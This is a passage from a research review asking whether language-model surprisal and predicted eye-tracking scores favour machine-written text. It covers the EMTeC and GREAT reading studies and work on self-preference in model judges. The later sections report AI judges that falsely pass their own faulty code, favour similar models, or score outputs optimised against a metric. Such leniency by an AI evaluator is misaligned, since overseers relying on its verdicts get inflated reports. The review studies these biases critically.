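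Three controls would help separate these explanations. Shuffling the gaze values among the tokens of a response would keep the extra parameters and computation but break the link between gaze values and particular words. Replacing gaze with surprisal would show whether any signal from another language model works as well as gaze. Replacing it with word length and frequency would show whether the eye-tracking data are needed. None of the four studies in the table reports any of these controls.

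| Study | Source of gaze | What the gaze version was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Predicted | The same reward model without gaze |
| Lee and colleagues | Predicted | Unspread gaze, and other ways of spreading it |
| Galliamov and colleagues | Predicted | Training without gaze |
| Bondar and colleagues | Recorded, with some predicted | Training without gaze, and the same penalty without its gaze term |

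Bondar and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of gaze. Removing the gaze term from their penalty, while keeping the rest, lowered accuracy on unfamiliar sentences from 79% to 74%, so most of the improvement over the untrained model depended on that term. They did not shuffle the recorded gaze between sentence pairs, which would have shown whether it mattered which sentences people had struggled with. Adding predicted gaze for 30 more pairs made almost no difference, but those predictions covered only counts of eye movements, not durations.

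### What preference labels can correct

If a developer uses surprisal as the score, any bias in the surprisal directly biases the result. A reward model, however, can learn to give a misleading feature little weight. Because it also receives the text as input, it can learn to compensate for errors that follow a recognisable pattern.

Suppose the predictor underestimates reading times for machine-written text by 10 milliseconds per word, and the reward model has learned to deduct 0.02 points per millisecond. Every machine-written answer then scores 0.2 points too high. The reward model would give such an answer a 55% chance of being preferred to a human-written answer that people like equally well, instead of 50%. If the training data include many such pairs and people split evenly on them, training will push the estimate back towards 50%, for example by teaching the model to deduct 0.2 points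 for typical chatbot phrasing.

This correction depends on pairs in which the error affects one response more than the other. When a model wrote both responses, both gain 0.2 points and the difference between them stays the same, so training doesn't correct the bonus. The bonus never arises when people wrote both, and volunteers wrote the replies in OASST1, so its labels can't correct a general bias towards machine-written text. HelpSteer2 may contain some mixed pairs, but neither Lopez-Cardona and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues give separate results for them.

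A shortage of labels limits the correction further. A few thousand labeled pairs may be enough for the model to learn that longer predicted reading times usually count against a response, and it then applies this rule to every word it scores. The model needs several pairs containing a particular stock phrase to learn that the prediction is wrong for that phrase.

The labels can also share the bias. A language model rated the responses in UltraFeedback. If it also rated machine phrasing higher, and preferred the machine's answer in 55% of the evenly matched pairs, the labels would agree exactly with the mistaken bonus and training would preserve it. Spreading the gaze brought its largest gain on UltraFeedback, but that isn't evidence of a shared bias, because the dataset is also nearly eight times as large as OASST1 and its pairs are easier to judge, since Lee and colleagues paired the best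 of about four responses with the worst.

People may choose a correct or thorough answer even when it is harder to read. A reward model trained on plentiful human labels could therefore predict their choices perfectly while its gaze features still mispredicted reading time.

The correction is least certain on text unlike the training pairs. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested their OASST1 models on RewardBench, a separate set of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, reasoning and safety. The best gaze versions scored 58% to 61%, against 41% to 51% for the text-only models. Gaze features helped on this unfamiliar material, but the text-only models were no better than guessing, and the best gaze versions still got about four in ten comparisons wrong. These figures don't show whether the errors favoured machine-written text.

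When a reward model is used to train a generator, the generator's writing changes and may become unlike any of the labeled text. Galliamov and colleagues guarded against this by checking the results with their separate reward model. But that model is also built on a language model, and it matched human preferences on only 69% of pairs in one of the two datasets. If both reward models shared a bias, the check would not reveal it.

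## How people read machine-written text

Researchers can check a scorer without relying on another language model by recording people as they read machine-written text. *EMTeC* (Bolliger, Haller and colleagues, 2024) is unusually well suited to this because it contains the texts, the probabilities the language models computed while generating them, and readers' eye movements.

### Three generators and five decoding methods

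The 107 participants in EMTeC were native English speakers. Each read 42 texts, averaging 87 words, that included stories, poems, arguments, summaries and news articles. The researchers didn't tell them that language models had written the texts. The texts came from three 2023 models: Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters; Mistral 7B Instruct; and WizardLM, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 2.

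Each generator answered the same prompts using several decoding methods, which are ways of choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. Beam search wasn't available for Phi-2 at the time. The table gives the average surprisal under GPT-2 and the average total reading time per word, leaving out words the reader never fixated.

| Decoding method | How it chooses | GPT-2 surprisal | Total reading time |
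|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | Takes the most likely token every time | 3.91 | 323 ms |
| Beam search | Extends the four likeliest partial texts in parallel and keeps the best | 3.95 | 331 ms |
| Ancestral sampling | Draws at random from all tokens, according to their probabilities | 4.12 | 329 ms |
| Top-k sampling | Draws from the 50 most likely tokens | 4.09 | 326 ms |
| Top-p sampling | Draws from the smallest set of tokens that covers 90% of the probability | 4.00 | 325 ms |

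Reading times differed little between decoding methods and didn't follow surprisal. Beam search produced the second most predictable text for GPT-2, but people spent the longest on it. Average reading times for the three generators were within 3 milliseconds of one another. The 2025 journal version of *EMTeC* adds a statistical analysis in which the effects of generator and decoding method were small and inconclusive.

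The three sampling methods also used a temperature of 0.8, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.8 and rescales the results to sum to one. This makes likely tokens more likely. In the earlier example about bread, the generator gave "gas", "bubbles" and "fizz" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At this temperature, it would choose them with probabilities of about 0.87, 0.065 and 0.065. If the generator scored its own text with the original probabilities, the average surprisal of the last word would fall from 0.92 bits to 0.71. For the readers in that example, it would fall only from 1.40 to 1.38. Decoding can therefore make text much more predictable for a related scorer while hardly changing how predictable it is for readers.

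EMTeC's texts differ from those of current chatbots because Bolliger and colleagues avoided generators trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model's scores guide the training. They suspected it might favour some decoding methods over others. They also kept only 42 of their 106 prompts, dropping any for which a model repeated the prompt or referred to itself as an AI. The texts may therefore lack some of the stock phrasing to which a related scorer would assign the lowest surprisal.

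### Do a generator's own probabilities predict reading times?

Bolliger, Haller and Jäger (2024), in *On the alignment of LM language generation and human language comprehension*, used these recordings to compare surprisal from five models: the three generators, the base version of Mistral 7B, and the smallest GPT-2. They also tested the entropy of each model's next-word probabilities.

Surprisal from every model improved predictions of first-pass time beyond word length and frequency. GPT-2 improved them most, followed by Phi-2, the two Mistral models and WizardLM. Log-likelihood rose by about 0.001 to 0.004 per observation. In a regression of this kind, a gain of 0.004 reduces the unexplained variation by about 0.8%, so even the best model's surprisal explained little of the variation in how long people spent on a word. Entropy also helped, though usually less than surprisal.

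GPT-2, which wrote none of the texts, thus predicted reading better than the models that did. Writing a text could make a model's surprisal a worse predictor of how people read it, but the difference may also be due to model size. The models' ranking follows their size, and surprisal from larger models tends to fit reading times worse on human-written text too. Each generator had written only about a third of the texts it scored in this analysis. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether each generator's fit is worse on its own texts than on the others', compared with GPT-2's fit on the same texts. Bolliger and colleagues don't report this comparison.

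There are two ways to get surprisal from a generator. One is to use the probabilities recorded while the model was writing. The other is to give the model the prompt and the finished text and recompute the probabilities. The recorded probabilities predicted first-pass time significantly better only for texts that WizardLM generated with greedy search and beam search. For Mistral's texts, surprisal recomputed with the base model predicted first-pass time significantly better than the recorded probabilities did under three of the five decoding methods.

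Bolliger and colleagues conclude from these results that one can't use a generator's uncertainty while writing a text to infer how hard people will find it. But the comparison is a weak test of circularity, because when the same model reads the same prompt and text, its probabilities should be nearly the same as when it wrote the text, apart from details such as formatting and decoding adjustments. Both versions of the score would then share any bias towards the model's own phrasing, so comparing them couldn't reveal it.

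The decoding method affected how closely surprisal tracked reading, but no method was consistently best. For texts that Mistral generated with ancestral sampling, GPT-2 surprisal predicted total reading time well but first-pass time poorly. Bolliger and colleagues also tested whether a given rise in surprisal slowed readers more under some decoding methods than others. They found several such differences for Mistral and suggest that its texts demand more effort. But a steeper response to surprisal doesn't mean that a text takes longer to read overall. Mistral's texts had the shortest average total reading time of the three generators, at 325 milliseconds per word, though the differences were tiny.

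### Correlation and average bias

A scorer can predict which words in a text will take longest to read and still badly underestimate the reading time for the whole text. Suppose a word takes 200 milliseconds to read, plus 5 milliseconds for each bit of surprisal for the reader. The scorer estimates surprisal correctly for human-written text, but its estimates are 2 bits too low for every machine-written word. The table shows three machine-written words, with reading times predicted from the relationship between surprisal and reading time in the human-written text.

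| Reader's surprisal | Scorer's surprisal | Actual time | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 2 bits | 220 ms | 210 ms |
| 6 bits | 4 bits | 230 ms | 220 ms |
| 10 bits | 8 bits | 250 ms | 240 ms |

The correlation between the scorer's surprisal and the actual times is perfect, yet every prediction is 10 milliseconds too low. Subtracting a constant from a variable never changes its correlation with anything. A regression fitted only to machine-written text hides the error too. With baseline a, slope b and an underestimate of c bits,

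reading time = a + b × reader's surprisal = (a + b × c) + b × scorer's surprisal

The fitted baseline rises from 200 to 210 milliseconds, and the gain in log-likelihood is the same as for a perfect scorer. Bolliger and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each combination of generator and decoding method, so each combination had its own baseline, which would absorb any constant error for that combination.

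Even a much smaller error could matter. Berzak and colleagues found that total reading time rises by 6.7 milliseconds per bit of surprisal, so an error of half a bit would change the predicted time by 3.4 milliseconds per word. That is almost the entire difference that RoBERTa-RT predicted between human-written news articles and their rewrites.

Correlation is also unaffected by scale. If a scorer halved every surprisal value, the correlation would stay the same and the fitted slope would double. Something similar may happen with real models, whose predictions seem too concentrated. Bolliger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg in which surprisal fitted reading times better when a temperature of about 2.5 flattened the probabilities. In the bread example, that temperature would change the probabilities of the three endings from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to roughly 0.53, 0.23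 and 0.23.

If a scorer's errors are large but random, its scores may correlate poorly with the reading times of single words even though its average over a long text is nearly right. The correlation, whether high or low, is not enough to tell whether a score favours machine-written text.

### The same surprisal, different reading times

EMTeC shows how far average surprisal and average reading time can come apart within machine-written text.

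| Text type | GPT-2 surprisal | Characters per word | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 3.60 | 4.6 | 273 ms |
| Text written around five key words | 3.60 | 5.4 | 338 ms |
| Non-fiction | 3.70 | 5.3 | 310 ms |
| News article written from a synopsis | 4.12 | 5.5 | 342 ms |
| Summary | 4.55 | 5.3 | 342 ms |
| Poetry | 5.74 | 4.5 | 404 ms |

Surprisal ranks the text types roughly correctly by reading time. But fiction and the key-word texts have the same average surprisal, and people spent 66 milliseconds longer per word on the key-word texts. At the 12.7 milliseconds per letter found by Berzak and colleagues, the longer words in the key-word texts would account for only about 10 of the 66 milliseconds. This mismatch isn't circularity, since GPT-2 wrote neither type. So a difference in reading time between human and machine text could have causes other than a scorer's bias, such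 as subject, layout or style.

*Genre Matters* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2025) analysed the same recordings, controlling for surprisal, word length and word frequency. Poetry still took longer than average to read, and fiction and non-fiction took less time. The effect of surprisal also varied by genre. In poems, an unpredictable word slowed first-pass reading less than usual, but had a larger effect on the time readers took to move past the word, including any time spent rereading earlier words. A scorer that applies one rate in milliseconds per bit to every kind of text would not capture this variation.

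Decoding methods alone mostly made no significant difference, but some did better with particular types of text. Beam search was associated with less rereading in fiction and more in summaries. These finer results are uncertain because the samples were small. There were only four prompts for poems, for example, so each decoding method produced between 8 and 12 poems. The analysis also didn't account for differences between individual texts, so one confusing poem could look like an effect of the decoding method.

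*Genre Matters* uses the same readers and texts as the 2024 comparison and takes surprisal only from GPT-2, so it isn't a replication. Bolliger and Jäger point out that EMTeC has no human-written texts. Its recordings therefore can't show whether a scorer underestimates the effort of reading machine text relative to human text. They could still show whether each generator is biased towards its own texts over those of the other two, because people spent almost the same time per word on all three generators' texts.

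### Eye movements and preference in GREAT

A newer dataset includes text from generators trained with human feedback, although these generators also date from 2023. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, tracked the eyes of 38 students, none of them native English speakers, as they read pairs of answers and said which they preferred. The dataset, GREAT, has 39 texts averaging 65 words. They come from six generators, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

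He and colleagues computed surprisal with LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023. The correlation between surprisal and fixation duration was 0.072, which was statistically significant but corresponds to only about 0.5% of the variation. The recordings had 60 measurements per second, compared with 2,000 in EMTeC. The correlation didn't control for word length or frequency, so even this weak relation may not be due to predictability.

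The study's main question was whether eye movements help predict which answers people prefer. The regressions used preference labels from MT-Bench, an existing collection of human judgments of chatbot answers. The table shows how much of the variation in these labels each set of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Surprisal of the answer | 6.2% |
| Three gaze measures | 9.9% |
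| Both | 11.9% |

On held-out data, adding gaze raised the correlation between predicted and actual labels from 0.308 to 0.337. He and colleagues also trained a small reward model to predict the students' own preferences. Where a student strongly preferred one answer, the best combination of gaze measures raised accuracy from 60.1% to 63.9%. The improvement was small, even though the gaze was measured from the people who read the answers, whereas GazeReward used predicted gaze.

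Answers with higher surprisal tended to have better labels, which He and colleagues attribute to readers liking novel or informative content. But their formula sums surprisal over all the tokens in an answer instead of averaging it, and their reported values range from about 50 to 350. At 2 units of surprisal per word, a 50-word answer scores 100 and an 80-word answer scores 160, although they are equally predictable. Because the regression doesn't control for length, a preference for longer answers could produce the same result. The number of backward eye movements, one of the three gaze measures, also tends to grow with length.

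The evidence is also weaker than the significance tests suggest. Surprisal has at most 39 distinct values, one for each text, but the regression counts every reading of a text as a separate observation. It accounts for differences between generators but not between texts. This may be why the reported p-value for surprisal is so small (2 × 10⁻¹⁷).

People spent more time per pixel of text on the answers they preferred and made more backward eye movements, but their total fixation time was lower. He and colleagues had predicted that faster reading, measured as less time per pixel, would go with higher quality. They found the opposite but describe it as support for their hypothesis. The result could equally mean that people read more slowly when they find an answer worthwhile, in which case preference is a poor substitute for ease of reading.

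GREAT could in principle help test for circularity, because half of its generators are related to the scorer, LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-13B is a larger model from the same family, and Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. The test would be to check whether LLaMA-7B underestimates reading times more for text from these three models than for text from the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

He and colleagues instead excluded the generator's identity as a predictor. They say in one place that it explained little of the variation in the scores, and in another that it was strongly correlated with them. They mainly argue that a model's name doesn't explain what makes a text good. That is reasonable for a study of text quality, but a test for circularity needs this variable. The regressions still kept a separate baseline for each generator, which could absorb a constant error in surprisal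 for the LLaMA family. With an average of six or seven texts per generator, the study could detect only a very large bias anyway.

### Comparisons with human writing

EMTeC and GREAT included no human-written texts, and neither did Säuberli and colleagues' test of steered stories with 24 readers. Cekini and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically studied how reading times differ between human texts and language models' rewrites of them.

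There is some evidence that machine-written text is easier to read. *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable* (Brown, 2025) describes a Danish experiment in which Microsoft's Copilot imitated Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard. Twelve adults each read six short texts, some by the original writers and some by Copilot. Their fixations were shorter on the imitations, which suggests easier reading. But their pupils were larger for the imitations of Andersen and Blixen, which can be a sign of greater effort.

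Copilot used shorter sentences and fewer long words than the human authors, which may be enough to explain the shorter fixations. The passages also differed in content. Because the authors wrote up to two centuries ago, the comparison is weak evidence of how a current chatbot compares with a present-day journalist.

Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) judged the human-written text more readable in only about 30% of pairs. They tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, so they weren't favouring texts because they believed a machine had written them. But these were ratings, and people may rate a text as readable because it is well organised, even if its individual words take no less time to read.

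The two studies can't show how much of machine text's low surprisal reflects easier reading, because neither compares surprisal with reading times for matched texts.

An older collection, mentioned in Bolliger and colleagues' description of EMTeC, comes closer to the design needed. It contains recordings of 20 Dutch-speaking students reading human and machine translations of *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*. Google Translate produced the machine translation in 2019, and its probabilities aren't available. Researchers could compute surprisal for both translations with another model and check whether surprisal underestimates reading times more for the machine translation. That would test for a general bias towards machine-written text, but not for the extra advantage a modern generator might get from a closely related scorer.

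## Whether model-based evaluators favour text like their own

Researchers have studied self-preference in models that rate the quality of translations, summaries and chatbot answers. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than an independent standard does. The results are relevant to surprisal because one suspected cause is that a model assigns higher probability to its own text. A surprisal scorer might have a similar bias and underestimate the effort of reading text from a related model, but the available reading data can't show whether it does.

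### Metrics computed from probabilities

The oldest evidence, from 2022 and 2023, concerns models that developers have since replaced. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) examined metrics that score a translation or summary from the source text alone, without comparing it to a human-written version. One could turn such a metric into a generator by searching for the output it scores highest. They conclude that scoring a system this way amounts to using one generator to evaluate another.

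A clear case is Prism-src, which scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model. Apart from the sign and the base of the logarithm, this is mean surprisal with the source sentence as context. The German word "Kater" means both "tomcat" and "hangover". For a sentence about a man who isn't ill but has a bad hangover, the human translation scored −1.6, while the mistranslation "he has only one powerful cat" scored better, at −0.4.

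Deutsch and colleagues found the cat translation by searching for outputs that Prism-src rates highly, so its good score is unsurprising. But ordinary translation systems, which nobody had optimised for the metric, also tended to score higher than the human translations. From German to English, only one system scored lower than the human translation. QuestEval, a summarisation metric, likewise rated nearly all the systems' summaries above the human-written ones.

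These metrics seem to give higher scores to text that resembles their own highest-scoring output. For each metric, Deutsch and colleagues took the highest-scoring output they could find and measured how closely each system's output resembled it. The average correlation between this resemblance and the system's score was 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for another translation metric, COMET-QE, and 0.88 for QuestEval.

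COMET-QE was less likely to score machine translations above human ones. Its developers had trained it on people's quality ratings of both human and machine translations. This fits the earlier argument that human data can correct a bias towards machine text if the data cover both kinds of writing.

Deutsch and colleagues assumed that the human translations were better and collected no new ratings to check this. They also cite a 2021 study by Agrawal and colleagues, which found no sign that resemblance to Prism-src's preferred output led the metric to rank systems wrongly. A metric can reward similarity to its own output and still rank systems correctly if the more similar systems are also the better ones.

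*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) tested whether models favour their own summaries. It used 20 language models both to summarise news articles and to score all the summaries by their log-probability given the article. The highest scores tended to occur where the evaluator and the generator were the same model. Better summaries alone would not explain this pattern, because every evaluator should then have rated the better model highly. The earlier formula does predict it, since KL(G || S) is zero when a model scores its own text.

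Shared training data sometimes mattered more than shared design. After fine-tuning on a collection of one-sentence summaries, Google's T5 models gave higher scores to Meta's BART models fine-tuned on the same collection than to T5 models without that fine-tuning. So, as with distilled scorers, choosing a scorer from another company may not avoid circularity.

Length complicates the results because many of the evaluators gave higher scores to longer summaries, and some of the BART models wrote the longest ones. The bias was weaker when the evaluators compared each summary with a human-written one rather than with the article. The evaluators' scores matched human ratings poorly, but Liu and colleagues had ratings for too few summaries to show how much self-preference contributed to the mismatch.

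### The familiarity explanation

When a model is used as a judge, its verdict need not depend on the probability it assigns to the text, so only an experiment can show whether it does. The best-known experiment is in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025), first released in 2024. It used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots. Eight of the chatbots also served as judges.

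Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference as how much more often a judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer than when they prefer the other one. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other. This difference of 0.52 was the largest among the eight judges, three of which had slightly negative values.

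This measure can be high even if the judge is impartial. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, that people and the judge each pick the better answer 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. People then prefer GPT-4's answer in 860 pairs, and the judge agrees in 770 of them, or 90%. People prefer the other answer in 140 pairs, mostly by mistake, and the judge agrees in only 50, or 36%. The difference is 0.54 without any favouritism. In the real data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of pairs, so this effect could account for much of the 0.52.

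To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the judge's perplexity on both answers in each pair. They sorted the pairs into bins by the difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and people chose a given answer in each bin. They could do this for six judges, four of which favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did.

Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. Within a perplexity bin, most judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. Since a model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, they concluded that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. In a further test, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which had written none of the answers, responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

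If this is right, choosing a judge that didn't write the text won't remove the bias when the text is highly probable under that judge. But Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest apparent bias. Answers with low perplexity may also differ from others in length or content, and sorting by perplexity doesn't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of perplexity.

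### Judging outputs that are known to fail

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided relying on human votes by using tasks that a program can check. IFEval sets instructions such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench tests computer code. Twelve models judged whether each output met individual criteria. A false pass occurs when the judge accepts an output that really fails the criterion. Pombal and colleagues then calculated

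ratio = false-pass rate for the judge's own outputs / average false-pass rate for unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient to both. The calculation excludes other models from the judge's family. The table gives results for six of the judges on LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | False passes, own outputs | False passes, unrelated outputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
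| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed other models' faulty code. It was also the best programmer of the twelve, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues controlled for this by using only tests that both GPT-5 and a comparison model had failed. The ratio was still between 5.5 and 12.3 with three comparison models.

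Even this doesn't show that GPT-5 favours its own style. A model that misinterprets a problem when writing code may misinterpret it in the same way when judging the code, and so pass its own faulty solution but reject one with a different fault. On IFEval, where the criteria are simpler, most ratios were between 1 and 1.3.

Pombal and colleagues also tested the familiarity explanation on nine judges whose probabilities they could obtain. For each judge, they sorted all the outputs into four equal groups by perplexity under that judge. If judges favour their own outputs only because these have low perplexity, the ratio should be about 1 within each group. In a separate test, they asked each judge whether it had written an output. Both tests included HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where a majority vote of five models stood in for the correct verdict.

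| Outputs compared | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter by perplexity | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Own outputs that the judge recognised | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Own outputs that it did not recognise | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The ratio of 1.48 suggests that low perplexity does not fully explain self-preference on code. But the group covers a quarter of all outputs, so a judge's own outputs may still have lower perplexity than the others in it. On HealthBench the remaining bias is tiny, and on IFEval the ratio is not statistically distinguishable from 1. The three groups with higher perplexity contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable results. Perplexity could therefore still explain a substantial part of the bias.

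Judges were more lenient towards outputs they recognised, although the difference on IFEval was small. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a similar link. A judge's tendency to mistakenly prefer its own answer correlated at 0.63 with its tendency to identify that answer as its own. But recognition may not be the cause of the preference. A judge could attribute an output to itself because the text has low perplexity, or because it contains the solution the judge would have given.

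### Preferences that perplexity doesn't explain

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked model judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. Most of the models tended to prefer the English answer when the question was in English. If this were only a preference for familiar text, the difference in perplexity between the two answers should explain it.

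Zhou and colleagues wanted perplexity to reflect an answer's content, not how closely its format matched the judge's usual one. They collected the judge's own reply to the question, then had GPT-4.1 insert each candidate answer into the wording of that reply. They calculated perplexity over the inserted words only. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was around −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone explained roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences.

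Adding the answer's language to the regression explained more of the variation, especially for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of this increase may come from errors in measuring perplexity. Tokenisation is another possible cause, since splitting Yoruba words into many pieces may lower their perplexity even if the whole words are rare in the model's training text.

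In another experiment, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The selections differed enough between models for a simple classifier to identify which model had made one 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The ten models then rated all the selections on seven-point scales without knowing their source.

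Seven models gave their own selections a higher average rating. But some models had made selections that nearly every judge rated highly, and some judges gave lower ratings than others. Chae and colleagues controlled for both. They also dropped two judges that barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings on every scale falling on two adjacent scores. The average advantage for a judge's own selections was then 0.003 points, compared with 0.18 with all ten judges included.

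This result is compatible with a preference for familiar phrasing, because every model used the same sentences and couldn't add its own. But it counts against the broader idea that judges favour whatever they would probably have chosen themselves. In a second experiment, labelling a selection as the judge's own, rather than another language model's, raised its rating by about 0.4 points regardless of who made it. Such labels shouldn't affect surprisal in the same way, because computing it doesn't involve asking the model what it thinks of the author.

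### Separating bias from better answers

If a judge chooses its own answers 70% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may simply be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, address this problem with gold judgments, which are verdicts from a source that researchers treat as correct. In their study, these came from three other language models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They define

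DBG score = share of pairs in which the judge prefers its own answer − share in which the gold judgments prefer it

For example, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of pairs, but its answers were better in 54.5% according to the gold judgments. Its DBG score is therefore −2.2 percentage points, which means that it slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing only the two judges would make Qwen seem biased towards itself, because Llama chose Qwen's answers in only 50.0% of pairs.

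The score also depends on how close the two answers are in quality. Chen and colleagues assume the same relationship between scores and preferences as in the reward models described earlier, where a bias of 0.2 points raises the preference for the judge's own answer from 50% to 55% if the two answers are equally good. If the judge's own answer is 2 points better, the same bias raises the preference only from 88% to 90%.

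Gold judgments from language models can also be biased. They agreed with people's choices 74% of the time on 100 pairs. If all three gold judges favoured typical machine phrasing as much as the judge under test did, subtracting their verdicts would hide that shared bias. The comparisons also included no human-written answers, so they can't show whether judges favour machine text in general.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that style matters. For this test, they removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold judges and had it rewrite both models' answers in the same style. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version.

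Smaller judges also had higher DBG scores. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 41.7, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. But a judge that picks at random chooses its own answers half the time, however bad they are. If its answers are better in only 8% of pairs according to the gold judgments, random choice alone produces a DBG score of 42 (50 minus 8).

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the competitor's. If the judge chooses the replacement as often as its own answer, its errors don't depend on having written the answer. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, the set of instructions Chen and colleagues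 had used.

| Judge size | Preference for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges performed close to chance and showed no special preference for their own answers. Larger judges made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors favoured their own answers. This is the opposite of the relationship between size and bias that Chen and colleagues reported.

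Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' difficulty with the questions. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

However, this control may remove too much to be a good test of circularity. To isolate a judge's preference for itself, Roytburg and colleagues subtracted its preference for other models' inferior answers. If the judge overrated those answers because the other models used similar phrasing, the subtraction removed that effect too. A surprisal score that favours text from all closely related models still has the circularity problem, even if it shows no extra preference for the scorer's own text.

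A medical study from November 2026, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compares rankings of the same answer by the model that wrote it and by outside judges, which holds the answer's quality fixed. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. The bias was only slightly smaller when the judges knew which model had written each answer than when this was hidden.

The gap can still exaggerate how much each judge overrates its own answers. Suppose three models write equally good answers, and each ranks its own first and the other two at random. Each model's answer then gets a rank of 1 from itself and an average rank of 2.5 from the other two. An impartial judge would rank it 2 on average, so a third of the 1.5-place gap comes from the other judges favouring their own answers.

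### Judges and the models they resemble

Avoiding self-preference by using a different model as the judge works only if the judge doesn't also favour models similar to itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with nine judges and 39 models. They measured similarity by how often two models would choose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

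similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each give the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on the right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and on one of the three wrong answers with probability 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.03. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. If the models agree with probability 0.7, their similarity is (0.7 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38.

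The models then answered 8,707 of the same questions without seeing the options, and each judge marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges marked more answers correct when the model was more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

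More accurate models tend to be more similar to capable judges, so accuracy explains some of the correlation. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. The control isn't perfect, because they measured accuracy on the multiple-choice version and some models may do relatively better when writing their own answers.

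Shared mistakes are a simple explanation for why a judge might favour text like its own. If the writer and the judge both learned the same wrong date for a battle, the judge will mark the answer as correct, even if it has no preference for the writer's phrasing. Shared knowledge can distort surprisal in a similar way, as in the earlier example of Elvis Presley's birthplace.

### From judging quality to estimating reading effort

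None of these judges estimated how hard a text would be for people to read, and none of the studies recorded reading times. The studies therefore can't show how much a model's surprisal scores understate the difficulty of its own text for readers.

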